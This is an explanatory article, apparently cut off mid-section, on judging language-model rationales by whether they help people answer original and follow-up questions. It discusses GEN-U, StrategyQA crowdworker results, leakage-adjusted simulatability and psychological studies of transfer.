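# Judging an Explanation by Whether It Helps with Similar Unseen Questions

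## What does it mean for an explanation to help a person?

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can give reasons for its answers in ordinary sentences. Researchers call such an explanation a *rationale*. One way to judge a rationale is to give it to a reader and see which questions the reader can then answer, including related questions that the model had not seen when it wrote the rationale. Joshi, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?*, turned this idea into an automatic score called GEN-U, in which a second language model replaces the human reader. The score is a proxy, or easier substitute, for measuring *human utility*, which is how much a rationale helps a person correctly answer a question they would otherwise get wrong.

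One question in the study was "Does 50 Cent get along with Jeffrey Atkins?" The correct answer is no. Jeffrey Atkins is the real name of the rapper Ja Rule, who has been feuding with 50 Cent, another New York rapper, since 1999. Many people have heard of the feud but don't know the name, so they have to guess. A helpful rationale, invented here as an example, would be "Jeffrey Atkins is Ja Rule. Ja Rule and 50 Cent have a long-running feud." Anyone who reads that can answer the question. A language model instead wrote that Atkins "is a musician who has recorded with 50 Cent" and has "a reputation for being a hard worker and a good friend". A reader who knows nothing else about Atkins will probably answer yes incorrectly.

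Both texts are short, fluent and on topic. Someone who doesn't already know the answer can't tell from the style which to believe.

### Four standards for a rationale

The misleading rationale about Atkins does well on *plausibility*, which is how convincing or sensible people find an explanation. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of the field, defines the term so that a plausible explanation doesn't have to be correct or reflect the model's actual reasoning. Researchers can easily measure plausibility by asking people, but their ratings don't necessarily show whether an explanation is useful.

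*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), a user study, gives a reason not to judge an explanation by whether people say it helped them. Participants rated whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They gave the best ratings to explanations that a model had produced afterwards and independently of the original reasoning. They gave the lowest ratings to the AI's reasoning traces, the text it writes while working towards an answer, which they called helpful in 56.5% of responses. The more convincing the explanations were, the worse participants became at noticing that the AI was wrong, even though they felt the explanations had helped them.

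*Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation reflects what led the AI to its answer. Researchers disagree about how faithful rationales are. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, calls models' explanations of themselves questionably faithful, partly because a model generates them by the same process as its predictions and has no separate information about how that process works. But *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that such explanations carried information about the model's behaviour for every model it evaluated. This dispute doesn't matter to a person who wants to know about Atkins and 50 Cent, because a faithful rationale can still mislead. If the model really did conclude that the two men get along because they had recorded together, its rationale was perfectly faithful but still leads the reader to the wrong answer.

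A faithful explanation should make an AI's answers easier to predict. *Simulatability* is how well a reader can predict the AI's own answers, right or wrong, from its explanation. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), annotators saw a model's answer to one question and guessed whether the model would answer yes or no to a related one, first without its explanation and then with it.

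An experimenter can ask a reader either to answer a question correctly or to predict the AI's answer. These tasks are easy to confuse because the materials look the same. In the Atkins example, if the model answered yes, a reader given its rationale will say yes in both tasks, which gains a point for predicting the model but loses one for answering the question. The two tasks would coincide for an AI that never made mistakes, but the three models that Joshi and colleagues studied got between 33% and 43% of their test questions wrong, so the choice of task matters a great deal there. Human utility belongs to the first task because it measures whether the person answers correctly, whatever the AI answered.

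### The test

Measuring human utility requires questions that people often can't answer unaided but could answer if given the missing facts. Joshi and colleagues therefore avoided some popular tasks, such as everyday common-sense questions, on which people already reason better than models and would learn little from a rationale. They took most of their material from StrategyQA, a set of 2,780 yes/no questions that Geva, Khashabi and colleagues presented in *Did Aristotle Use a Laptop?* (2021). They designed the questions to require reasoning steps that the wording does not spell out. To answer the title question, for example, the reader has to think of comparing Aristotle's lifetime with the date of the laptop's invention without being told to.

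StrategyQA's questions are odd because of how they were written and filtered. Geva and colleagues gave each crowdworker a term from Wikipedia and a required answer, yes or no, and the worker invented a question with that answer and listed the facts needed to reach it. A panel of five language models then tried the question, which was discarded as too easy if four of them got it right. A second panel, which kept training on the questions already collected, screened out recurring patterns. One question that passed, which the Allen Institute for AI displays on the dataset's page, is whether growing seedless cucumbers is good for a gardener with entomophobia. The answer is yes, because entomophobia is a fear of insects, ordinary cucumber plants need insects to pollinate them, and seedless fruit needs no pollination. Most people lack at least one of those facts, and a rationale of three short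 sentences can supply them all.

Joshi and colleagues also used OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions with several answer options. On both sets the procedure was the same:

1. A person sees the question alone and answers it.
2. The rationale appears.
3. The person answers the same question again.

The researchers then compare both answers with the correct one. Write $y$ for the correct answer, $y_h$ for the person's first answer and $y_{hr}$ for the answer after reading the rationale. The rationale is *useful* if $y_h \neq y$ and $y_{hr} = y$. It is *not useful* if $y_{hr} \neq y$, whatever the first answer was. It is *unsure* if $y_h = y$ and $y_{hr} = y$. There are four possible paths through the test, and they share three labels:

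| First answer | Answer after the rationale | Label |
|---|---|---|
| wrong | right | useful |
| wrong | wrong | not useful |
| right | wrong | not useful |
| right | right | unsure |

"Unsure" means that the researchers can't tell whether the rationale helped, not that the person was unsure. Someone who was right from the start may have already known the answer, or the question may have been easy.

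For the main experiment they used 458 StrategyQA questions, held out from the data with public answers because the official test set has none. Three models each wrote a rationale for every question. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), had six examples in its prompt. T5-3B, with 3 billion parameters, was trained on 128 examples, and T5-Large, with 770 million, on the full training set. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, read the rationales after passing a qualification test. Five workers judged each item, and the majority answer counted.

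### What the crowdworkers did

Most rationales did not turn a wrong answer into a right one. The figures are percentages of the rationales in each column:

| Dataset | Label | All models | GPT-3 | T5-3B | T5-Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | useful | 17.83 | 20.30 | 18.12 | 15.06 |
| StrategyQA | not useful | 35.00 | 25.76 | 35.15 | 44.10 |
| StrategyQA | unsure | 47.16 | 53.93 | 46.72 | 40.82 |
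| OpenBookQA | useful | 15.26 | 16.06 | 14.85 | 14.85 |
| OpenBookQA | not useful | 54.88 | 54.21 | 50.60 | 59.83 |
| OpenBookQA | unsure | 29.85 | 29.71 | 34.53 | 25.30 |

On StrategyQA, 245 of the 1,374 rationales were useful. T5-Large answered the StrategyQA questions best of the three models, with 67% correct against 60% for GPT-3, yet its rationales left people with a wrong answer more often than the other two models' did. A model can evidently learn to pick the right answer without learning to write rationales that lead people to it.

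These models date from around 2020, so we can't use the percentages to estimate how often a current model's rationales help. The test itself is less dated because it doesn't depend on which model wrote the text.

A rationale can also pass the test without being true. Joshi and colleagues give an example of a useful rationale for the question whether Al Capone could have read works from the Harlem Renaissance, to which the correct answer is yes. The model's rationale gave the late 1600s as the start of the Harlem Renaissance and 1888 as the year of Capone's birth. In fact, the movement took place in the 1920s and 1930s, and Capone was born in 1899. Readers inferred from the rationale that the books existed by the time Capone could read and changed their answer to yes, so the rationale counted as useful. But they also came away with two false dates. This did no harm if they needed only a yes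 or no, but it could mislead them if they relied on either date to answer another question.

A similar point applies to *leakage*, where an explanation gives away the answer and the reader can copy it without understanding anything. A rationale for the cucumber question that said only "so the answer is yes" could also count as useful. This is one reason to look beyond the original question, for which the model wrote the rationale, to follow-up questions that the reader can't answer by copying.

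### Where the labels are too coarse

Joshi and colleagues describe the not-useful rationales as ones that "mislead humans to select the incorrect answer", but their rule doesn't support so strong a reading. A person who changed from a right answer to a wrong one probably was misled, but the rule gives the same label when a person was wrong both before and after reading the rationale, and that person may just have read something irrelevant. Another of their not-useful examples asks whether the gods Apollo and Baldur share similar interests, to which the official answer is yes. The rationale describes Apollo as god of the sun and the arts and Baldur as god of light and peace, which is reasonable as far as it goes and even hints at the right answer. The label doesn't show whether people changed their answer from yes to no after reading it or had answered no from the start.

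This matters for the headline result, as a little arithmetic on StrategyQA shows. After reading, the majority was right on the useful and the unsure items together, which is 17.83% + 47.16%, or about 65%. Before reading, it was right on the unsure items plus those where the rationale turned a right answer into a wrong one. Call that last share $m$. The overall effect of the rationales on accuracy is then

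$$(17.83 + 47.16) - (47.16 + m) = 17.83 - m$$

percentage points. All that the three shares reveal about $m$ is that it lies somewhere between 0 and 35. So the rationales may have raised people's accuracy by as much as 18 points or lowered it by as much as 17, and the published distribution fits either story. Fortunately the question has an answer in the data that Joshi and colleagues released, which record the majority's answer before and after each StrategyQA rationale. Anyone who wants to separate the misled from the merely unhelped can do so.

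The unsure label has the opposite fault, because it may hide real help. Someone who knows nothing will still get a yes/no question right about half the time. One unsure item was whether gorillas fight with panda bears, and its rationale was that gorillas are native to Africa and pandas to China. A reader who had guessed no on a hunch now has a good reason for the answer. The explanation seems to have clearly helped that reader, but the test can't register it. Even with flawless rationales, the useful share could not exceed the share of questions that people got wrong at first, which here was between 18% and 53%, so 17.83% is not a score out of 100.

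An easy improvement would be to ask people how confident they are in each answer, so that a change from a guess to a firm answer is recorded. Annotators in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* rated their confidence in each guess, though their task was to predict the model's behavior.

Majority voting loses more detail. If three of five workers are wrong at first and one of them changes to the right answer, the majority flips and the rationale is labeled useful. If all five are wrong and two of them change to the right answer, the majority is still wrong and the rationale is labeled not useful, although it helped twice as many people. Voting does protect the label against an occasional careless worker, which helps when people spend about 37 seconds on an item, but the label then describes a small group, while human utility is defined for one person.

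Geva and colleagues report that people answer 87% of StrategyQA questions correctly, which is hard to reconcile with choosing the dataset as one where people do not already beat the models. The crowdworkers evidently did worse, since their majority answer was correct only 65% of the time even with a rationale. They also disagreed a lot. Before they saw a rationale, their agreement was just 0.18 on Krippendorff's alpha, a scale on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Joshi and colleagues attribute this to questions that depend on facts a person may or may not know. Many first answers were probably close to guesses.

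People who guess may change their answer when asked again, and the experiment had no group that answered twice without seeing a rationale in between. If readers ignored the text and tossed a coin for each answer, they would go from wrong to right a quarter of the time. The rule would then label 25% of the rationales useful, a higher share than any of the three models achieved. Real people mostly repeat the answer they gave a minute earlier, so chance must contribute much less than that, though probably more than zero. Some people will also have changed their minds simply because they reconsidered the question when asked again.

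Some evidence suggests that the rationales themselves influenced the workers' answers. Agreement among workers rose from 0.18 to 0.47 after they read GPT-3's rationales, which independent random guessing would not produce. It rose only to 0.24 for T5-Large, so the finding that 15% of its rationales were useful is more doubtful. However, higher agreement does not necessarily mean higher accuracy, because the same bad rationale can lead five people to the same wrong answer.

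The instructions may have encouraged this. They included notices meant to make sure that workers used the explanations, and a worked example on the question "Can surgery prevent an existential crisis?" In the example, the worker first answers no, then changes the answer to yes after reading that an existential crisis is a crisis of meaning and that surgery can help people find meaning. A sceptical reader might have stayed with no. Workers who followed the example would defer to rationales more readily than people normally do, which would inflate the numbers of both useful and misleading rationales.

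More recent studies have included people who get no explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared two groups who received written explanations while they assessed claims with an AI's advice and a third group who received none. Several people in the third group said they used the AI's numerical uncertainty as a cue to be more sceptical. People without an explanation still reason from other information, so a test of human utility should subtract how well they perform without one. Joshi and colleagues' design would need a second set of crowdworkers who see each question twice with no explanation in between.

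## Why use help on similar questions as a substitute for tests on people?

Tests on people are slow and expensive. For StrategyQA alone, Joshi and colleagues collected five judgments on each of 1,374 rationales. At about 37 seconds each, those 6,870 judgments took about 71 hours, which would cost a little over $1,000 at $15 an hour. A research group can afford that once, but it needs new judgments whenever a changed model produces new rationales. Training a model to write more useful rationales would require fresh judgments throughout training, which Joshi and colleagues call infeasible.

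Tests on people take preparation as well as wages. Before the main experiment, the researchers tried the task out among themselves, then in a test version of Mechanical Turk, then on small batches of workers. They wrote qualification questions by hand and removed people who finished an item in under five seconds. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) checked an automatic score by doing the reader's job themselves. They gave 1,800 separate answers for 600 items, which were less than 1% of their data.

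Even after all this work, the results are noisy. People agreed little in their answers before they saw the rationale (Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.18), so researchers need several people for each item.

### Cheaper measures

Researchers already know how often a model answers correctly, so its accuracy would be the cheapest substitute of all. It seems a reasonable one, because a reader who believes a rationale will usually adopt the model's answer. Joshi and colleagues checked whether the rationales of correct answers were the useful ones. They used a statistic called Theil's U, which measures how much knowing one category reduces uncertainty about another:

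$$U = \frac{H(L) - H(L \mid C)}{H(L)}$$

Here $L$ is the label (useful, not useful or unsure), $C$ is whether the model answered correctly, and $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. $U$ is 0 if knowing $C$ doesn't help in guessing $L$, and 1 if $C$ determines $L$ completely. $U$ was 0.035 on StrategyQA and 0.022 on OpenBookQA.

That is very weak, but not zero. If there were only two labels, both equally common, a clue that pointed to the right one 61% of the time would also have a $U$ of 0.035. Results on StrategyQA differed by model. GPT-3's 0.111 corresponds to a clue that is right 69% of the time, and T5-Large's 0.005 to one that is right 54% of the time, barely better than chance. T5-Large was the most accurate of the three models, but its accuracy was the least useful for predicting whether a rationale would help.

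Crowdworkers who read a model's rationales can be more or less accurate than the model. After they read GPT-3's rationales, their majority answer was right on 74% of questions, while GPT-3 was right on 60%. So on at least 14% of the questions, the majority reached the right answer with a rationale from a model that had answered wrongly. With T5-Large, the model was right on 67% and the majority on 56%, so on at least 11% of the questions the model was right and the majority was wrong.

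Another common method compares the rationale with a reference rationale that a person wrote. Joshi and colleagues did this with BERTScore, which uses a language model to represent each word's meaning in context and then matches up the words of the two texts. They measured the connection with human utility by the correlation ratio, which is 0 if useful and useless rationales resemble the reference equally on average, and 1 if usefulness accounts for all the variation in resemblance. The ratio was 0.041 on StrategyQA, so usefulness accounted for less than 0.2% of the variation (the square of the ratio).

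A rationale's resemblance to a reference rationale is a poor measure of its quality. One StrategyQA question asks whether the Moscow Kremlin could fit inside Disneyland, and the reference rationale gives their areas as 68 and 85 acres, respectively. If a model swapped the two numbers, its rationale would contain the same words but lead the reader to the wrong answer. A model could also write a good rationale using different facts and get a low score.

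Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, found a similar weakness in HotpotQA, a public ranking of question-answering systems. Each system reads parts of ten Wikipedia articles, answers a question and picks out the sentences that support its answer. Its scores depend on how closely the answer and sentences match those that human annotators chose. Schuff and colleagues asked crowdworkers to rate explanations from ten of the ranked systems and from five artificial ones added for comparison. The scores correlated poorly with the crowdworkers' ratings, and they became less informative the more researchers used them as a target. The second finding is an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less useful once people try to maximize it. Any substitute for tests on people runs this risk, including one built on follow-up questions.

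However, Schuff and colleagues compared the scores with people's ratings, which don't always match how well people perform. Their paper cites a 2020 study by Buçinca and colleagues in which people rated one of two decision aids as more helpful and trustworthy but performed significantly better with the other.

Kunz, Jirénius and colleagues (2022), in *Human Ratings Do Not Reflect Downstream Utility*, found that explanations people rated much worse were just as useful to a language model. They trained two versions of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on common-sense questions. One learned only to explain the answers, and the other learned to answer and explain together. Three of the researchers rated a sample of the explanations and found valid reasoning in 28.5% of those from the first version and 10.7% of those from the second. The team then gave the explanations to BERT, another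 small language model, which they had trained to choose among five possible answers using such explanations. BERT was right 46.0% of the time with the first version's explanations, 46.8% with the second's and 33.8% with none.

One of the questions was how an archaeologist felt on seeing artifacts he knew were fake, and the models had to explain why "painful memories" was a wrong answer. The first version wrote "Painful memories is not a feeling", which is sensible but adds nothing. The second wrote that a person "in fear of being embarrassed is called a bad person". Kunz and colleagues suggest that this nonsense might still help BERT, because a word like "embarrassed" is a clue to what the right answer could be. Their experiment gives a reason to be wary of replacing people with a reader model, which may benefit from text that a person would find useless. It doesn't show that ratings fail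 to predict which explanations help people, since no person used the explanations to answer questions.

Joshi and colleagues also looked for visible properties that useful rationales share. Crowdworkers marked StrategyQA rationales yes or no on eight of them:

- grammaticality
- validity, meaning that the facts are true
- coherence, meaning that the rationale contains no irrelevant inventions
- conciseness
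- leakage
- novelty, meaning that the rationale adds information to the question
- association, meaning that it supports the model's answer
- contrast, meaning that it favors that answer over the alternative

They then fitted a statistical model to predict whether a person would answer correctly after reading a rationale. It accounted for the question, the model that wrote the rationale, and whether the person's first answer was correct.

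No single property made much difference. The model's estimated chance of success was 37% for concise rationales and 33% for the rest. Validity made a difference of about three points. Novel rationales, which added information, had a slightly lower chance than those that didn't (33% against 37%), although Joshi and colleagues name novelty among the properties associated with human utility. Novelty did better in combination with other properties. The best pair was grammaticality and leakage, but for each of the ten best pairs the estimated effect was smaller than its standard deviation, so any of them could be due to chance. A rationale with every property except coherence and association had a 53% chance of success.

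These estimates deserve little weight. Joshi and colleagues describe the outcome as a correct answer after reading the rationale. The crowd's majority answered correctly 65% of the time, which is hard to reconcile with estimated chances of around 35%. The properties would be a poor substitute for tests on people in any case, because people have to judge them too. Those judges agreed little, with an average alpha between 0.17 and 0.27 depending on who wrote the rationale. Another problem is that the most successful combination includes leakage, so a rationale could do well simply by giving the answer away.

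### Leakage

Any explanation can help with its original question by stating the right answer. Researchers can't simply discard the ones that do, because good explanations usually give the answer away too. Hase and colleagues measured this leakage by having a language model guess the answer from the explanation alone. They estimated that explanations written by people leaked the answer about 85% of the time on a set of common-sense questions, and about 97% of the time on a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Leakage was also the best predictor of how highly crowdworkers rated an explanation.

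Their remedy was a score called leakage-adjusted simulatability, or LAS. A reader model tries to predict the AI's answer three times: from the question alone, from the explanation alone, and from both together. If it succeeds from the explanation alone, the explanation counts as leaking. For item $i$, let $b_i$ be 1 if the reader is right with the question alone and 0 if it is wrong, and let $a_i$ be the same for the question and explanation together. The explanation's effect on that item is $a_i - b_i$, which can be 1, 0 or −1. Hase and colleagues average the effect separately over the $n_0$ explanations that don't leak and the $n_1$ that do, then take the midpoint:

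$$\text{LAS}_0 = \frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{i\,\text{not leaking}} (a_i - b_i), \qquad \text{LAS}_1 = \frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i\,\text{leaking}} (a_i - b_i)$$

$$\text{LAS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{LAS}_0 + \text{LAS}_1\right)$$

Suppose that a model writes 100 explanations, and 80 of them leak:

| Group | Explanations | Reader right without | Reader right with | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 80 | 50 | 76 | 0.325 |
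| Not leaking | 20 | 10 | 9 | −0.05 |

Overall, the reader goes from 60 right answers to 85, an improvement of 0.25. LAS is only about 0.14 because it gives the 20 explanations that don't leak the same total weight as the 80 that do, and those 20 made the reader slightly less accurate.

The adjustment can reverse a ranking. On the common-sense questions, the reader correctly predicted 92% of the answers of one of Hase and colleagues' models when given that model's explanations, and 90% of people's answers when given people's explanations. But LAS was −1.3 percentage points for the model's explanations and 14.7 for the people's. LAS measures simulatability, so the reader tries to predict the AI's answer rather than the correct one, but researchers could make the same adjustment with the correct answer as the target.

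Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, object that the adjustment fails when leakage is very common. If every explanation leaks, the second group is empty and the score is undefined. If 99 out of 100 leak, the remaining one counts for half the score. In the example above, a single non-leaking explanation that happened to have an effect of 1 would raise LAS to about 0.66 if the other 99 kept their average of 0.325. They also doubt that averaging the two groups solves the problem, because the reader may still be copying within the leaking group.

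Testing the reader on a new question deals with copying more directly. For the question about seedless cucumbers and the gardener who fears insects, a rationale could succeed by saying only "so the answer is yes". If the new question is whether ordinary cucumbers would suit the same gardener, the answer is no, because they need insects for pollination. A reader who copies "yes" gets this wrong, while one who has read about insects and pollination can work it out. But copying works as well as before if the new question merely rewords the original, because the answer is still yes.

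Follow-up questions are a better test of what a rationale adds to the model's answer, and a person who wants only the answer doesn't need a rationale. But these questions depart from the original definition of human utility, which requires only that the person answer correctly. Leakage is arguably not a fault under that definition, because someone who copies a correct answer does answer correctly. A follow-up test that marks down such a rationale is therefore measuring something other than human utility.

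### Explanations as teaching

Teachers deal with copying in much the same way, by setting a new exercise after showing the class a worked example. Pruthi and colleagues built a test of explanations on this principle, which they illustrate with a university admissions committee. An applicant who wants to predict the committee's decisions can study past applications and their outcomes. If the committee also gave reasons for those decisions, the applicant should get better at predicting new ones that come without reasons. A reason such as "We received far too many applications" wouldn't help, because it doesn't explain why one person got in and another didn't.

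In their terms, the committee is the teacher and the applicant is the student. Let $A$ be the share of new cases on which the student's prediction matches the teacher's decision. The value of the explanations is

$$A_{\text{with explanations}} - A_{\text{without explanations}},$$

where "with" and "without" refer only to the training period. Neither student sees an explanation during the test.

Pruthi and colleagues tried this on film reviews, which the teacher sorted into positive and negative. The students were language models, and the explanations were highlighted words rather than sentences. When people acted as teachers and marked the passages that had swayed them, a student that learned from 600 reviews improved from 75.5% to 81.5%. With 1,200 reviews, the improvement shrank to about three points. The students also did worse as the researchers randomly erased more of the highlighting.

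They then replaced the human teachers with a language model and compared seven automatic methods of choosing which words to highlight. They also included a cheat that highlighted the first tenth of a review if the teacher's verdict was positive and the next tenth if it was negative. Anyone who saw this highlighting during the test could tell the verdict without reading the review, but it didn't help students predict the verdicts on new reviews. One student that trained on 1,000 reviews scored 91.5% without highlighting, 93.9% with the best of the seven methods and 82.8% with the cheat.

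The protection isn't perfect. Pruthi and colleagues conclude that the cheat never beat having no explanation, but one of their weaker students, which trained on 4,000 reviews, scored 71.1% without highlighting and 77.4% with the cheat. Highlighting words at random raised its score to 75.8%, so the student evidently benefited from the extra training task whatever the highlighting contained. Random highlighting is therefore a fairer baseline than no highlighting, and the best method still beat it, scoring 79.5%.

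A test with people found no clear benefit. Thirty crowdworkers, in three groups, studied 40 reviews with highlighting and then guessed the model's verdict on 20 new ones without it. Half the reviews were ones the model had got wrong, so that workers couldn't succeed just by judging the reviews themselves. The groups that saw two real highlighting methods averaged 68% and 69%, and the group that saw random highlighting averaged 75%, but none of the differences was statistically significant. With about ten people in each group, the study could have missed a real benefit, but the only good evidence for the method still comes from machine students.

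Joshi and colleagues' test is easier to pass because readers can still see the rationale when they answer a follow-up question, while Pruthi and colleagues' students can't see the explanations during their test. Readers can therefore sometimes copy the answer even to a new question. If the cucumber rationale says that seedless fruit needs no pollination, and the follow-up question is whether seedless fruit needs pollination, the reader only has to find the sentence. Pruthi and colleagues' students also predict the teacher's answer, whether or not it is correct, which is a form of simulatability. Their results therefore support testing explanations on new cases, but they don't show that a rationale that helps with follow-up questions also helped with the original question.

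### Transfer in people

Psychologists have studied for decades whether people can apply what they learned from one case to another. In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) asked people how a doctor could destroy a tumor with rays that, at full strength, would also destroy the healthy tissue around it. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumor from different directions. Some people had first read a story about a general who captures a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along different roads. They usually found the matching solution if they got a hint to use the story, but only about a fifth made the connection without the hint.

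According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Analogy*, an earlier case can greatly help people understand a new one, but they often fail to think of it, even when they can be shown to remember it. A follow-up test removes that obstacle, because the rationale is on the screen and Joshi and colleagues told their workers to use it. The test therefore measures how well people can apply a rationale when someone points them to it. They would probably apply it much less often if they met the follow-up question a week later.

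In a second set of experiments, published in 1983, Gick and Holyoak had some people read two stories with the same kind of solution and describe what the stories had in common. As Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) recount, people whose descriptions included more of the solution's key features were more likely to solve the new problem, both before and after a hint. If transfer depends on grasping the general idea, it is a reasonable sign that someone has understood an explanation. However, the link might partly reflect ability, since people who are good at solving problems may also be good at writing descriptions.

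Williams and Lombrozo (2010), in *The Role of Explanation in Discovery and Generalization*, showed people eight pictures of robots from two invented categories, "glorps" and "drents". Body shape was the obvious difference, with three of the four glorps square and three of the four drents round. Foot shape was a subtler difference but worked for all eight, since glorps had pointy feet and drents had flat ones. In the first experiment, 75 people explained why each robot might belong to its category and another 75 described each robot. Those who explained were more likely to discover the rule about feet. The researchers also asked about robots with feet that nobody had seen before, so they could distinguish people who understood the rule from people who remembered particular shapes. People who described the robots remembered more details of them.

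However, the participants in this experiment wrote their own explanations. Williams and Lombrozo argue that explaining helps because it makes people look for a pattern that covers every case. Someone who reads a finished rationale can skip that search. The experiment shows that explanation and generalization are linked, but it doesn't show that reading an explanation has the same benefit as writing one.

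Lombrozo and Gwynne (2014), in *Explanation and inference*, studied a situation closer to the reader's. They told people about an invented plant called a narp, whose speckled pattern comes from a gene and attracts butterflies that help with pollination. The pattern can therefore be explained by its cause or by its function. In their second experiment, they gave some participants one of these explanations, then asked how likely other speckled plants were to share further properties of the narp's pattern, such as high contrast. People given the explanation by function were more likely to extend the property to plants whose speckles served the same function. Explanations by cause had a similar but weaker effect. Everyone knew both the cause and the function, so the difference came from the explanation and not from extra facts.

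This study showed that an explanation influences which new cases people apply their knowledge to. That is narrower than the claim Joshi and colleagues cite it for, that explanations by people help others generalize to unknown circumstances. The experiment couldn't show that explanations made people more accurate, because narps don't exist and there was no correct answer about which plants share their properties. The finding is still a useful warning for anyone who writes follow-up questions. A rationale that explains the narp's speckles by pollination may help with questions about butterflies but not with questions about genes, so its score will depend on which questions the researcher asks.

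### Two assumptions

These arguments make transfer a sensible thing to measure, but an automatic score such as GEN-U can stand in for a test on people only if two assumptions hold:

1. A person's gain on follow-up questions tracks that person's gain on the original question.
2. A reader model's gain on follow-up questions tracks a person's gain on them.

Either assumption can fail without the other. The first is that a rationale that helps a person with the original question also helps with similar ones. This fails when the rationale only states the answer, which doesn't help with a new question. The second is that a rationale that helps people also helps the reader model. This fails when the rationale adds nothing to what the model learned in training. For example, a model trained on a lot of text about rap music can already identify Jeffrey Atkins as Ja Rule, so a rationale that supplies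 this fact could help most people and leave the model's answers unchanged. The second assumption also fails when a rationale helps the model but not people, as with the nonsense that helped BERT.

The first assumption is about a single person, so a proper test needs the same people to answer both kinds of question. Because the workers on the follow-up task might not have done the earlier one, Joshi and colleagues had them answer the original question before and after reading its rationale, and then answer the follow-up question.

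It isn't enough, however, to confirm each assumption separately and join the results. Suppose that people's gains on the original and follow-up questions have a correlation of $r_1$, and that people's and the reader model's gains on the follow-ups have a correlation of $r_2$. The correlation between the reader model's gains and people's gains on the original questions could then be as low as

$$r_1 r_2 - \sqrt{(1 - r_1^2)(1 - r_2^2)}.$$

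If both correlations are 0.7, which most researchers would consider strong, the correlation between the automatic score and human utility could be as low as −0.02, which is effectively none. If both are 0.9, it must be at least 0.62. Researchers therefore also have to compare the reader model's score directly with what people did on the original questions.

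## How are the similar questions chosen?

The result of a follow-up test depends on which questions the researcher asks, as the experiment with the speckled narps suggested. Joshi and colleagues used three kinds of follow-up question for StrategyQA. Their published examples are:

| Kind | Original question (answer) | Reference rationale, shortened | Follow-up question (answer) |
|---|---|---|---|
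| Rephrase | Was Iggy Pop named after his father? (yes) | The singer's birth name is James Newell Osterberg Jr. and his father's is James Newell Osterberg Sr. | Was Iggy Pop's name derived from his father? (yes) |
| Counterfactual | Can the Moscow Kremlin fit inside Disneyland? (yes) | The Kremlin covers 68 acres and Disneyland 85. | Is the Moscow Kremlin bigger than Disneyland? (no) |
| Similar reasoning | Can fruits rich in vitamin C be bad for health? (yes) | Oranges are rich in vitamin C, and their acid can wear down teeth. Too much vitamin C can cause nausea. | Can oranges be bad for health? (yes) |

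A *rephrase* has new wording but the same meaning and answer. Joshi and colleagues ruled out trivial edits, such as a changed preposition or a missing adverb. A reader who gets the original right but the rephrase wrong was probably guessing, while one who gets both right may have understood the rationale or may have copied its answer. Because a rephrase nearly repeats the original test, results on it should agree well with human utility, but they show little about understanding.

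A *counterfactual* question has the opposite answer to the original, so someone who copies the original answer will get it wrong. (Many researchers use the word more loosely, for any altered version of a question.) However, if a counterfactual only turns the original question around, the original answer is enough to work out the new one. Anyone who learns that the Kremlin fits inside Disneyland can conclude that the Kremlin isn't bigger, without knowing either area. A counterfactual that changes the case, such as the earlier question about ordinary cucumbers, is harder to answer this way. Readers who knew that a question was a counterfactual could also just reverse the original answer, so Joshi and colleagues didn't tell their crowdworkers about the three kinds of question.

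A *similar reasoning* question either applies the reasoning to something new or uses one step of the original reasoning. The second kind may only require the reader to find the right sentence, not to transfer the reasoning. The question about oranges is of this kind, since the fact that oranges can damage teeth is already in the rationale. It's easier than the original question, which also requires the reader to connect oranges with vitamin C.

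### Writing and checking the questions

GPT-3 wrote the drafts. For each kind, Joshi and colleagues gave it a short instruction and six worked examples, which stayed the same for every original question. The examples of counterfactuals and similar reasoning included the reference facts, so GPT-3 had those facts when it wrote these two kinds. The researchers generated five drafts of each kind at a temperature of 0.7, a setting that makes the output vary between attempts.

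Three crowdworkers then checked whether each draft was the right kind of question and whether someone could answer it using the reference rationale. For similar-reasoning questions, they also checked the answer. For the other two kinds, the researchers assumed that a rephrased question had the same answer as the original and that a counterfactual question had the opposite answer. The workers' agreement was high, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.68.

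| Part of the data | Original questions | Follow-up questions | Average per original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 1,648 | 9,659 | 5.86 |
| Validation | 184 | 1,164 | 6.32 |
| Test | 458 | 2,608 | 5.70 |

Fifteen drafts for each of the 2,290 original questions would make 34,350, so about 39% were kept. The rest were presumably duplicates or failed the check.

All this checking weakens the argument that follow-up questions save money. For the test questions alone, three checks on each surviving follow-up required 7,824 judgments, more than the 6,870 that the researchers collected to test the rationales on people directly. The follow-ups become cheaper only if they are reused, which works for any number of new rationales but only for the same original questions. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that their method still depends on people to filter the drafts.

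Some of the worked examples that GPT-3 had to imitate are faulty. One original question is whether a Yeti would probably have prehensile (grasping) limbs. Its supposed counterfactual is whether a Yeti can grasp items with its hands or toes, but the answer to both is yes. The examples of similar reasoning include the question whether a Yeti will *fail* to grasp items, with the answer given as "True". Someone seems to have swapped the last two questions.

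Another weakness is that all twelve worked examples of rephrases and similar reasoning have the answer "True". This may have made GPT-3 more likely to write similar-reasoning questions whose answer is yes, which would favor any reader who tends to say yes. The files that Joshi and colleagues released list the answer and kind of every follow-up, so other researchers can check whether the answers are balanced.

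### Questions that favor the reference rationale

Checking each follow-up against the reference rationale helps remove questions that would only add noise. If a question can't be answered from a carefully written explanation, it probably can't be answered from a model's rationale either. But the check also favors questions that suit the reference rationale and the facts it happens to contain.

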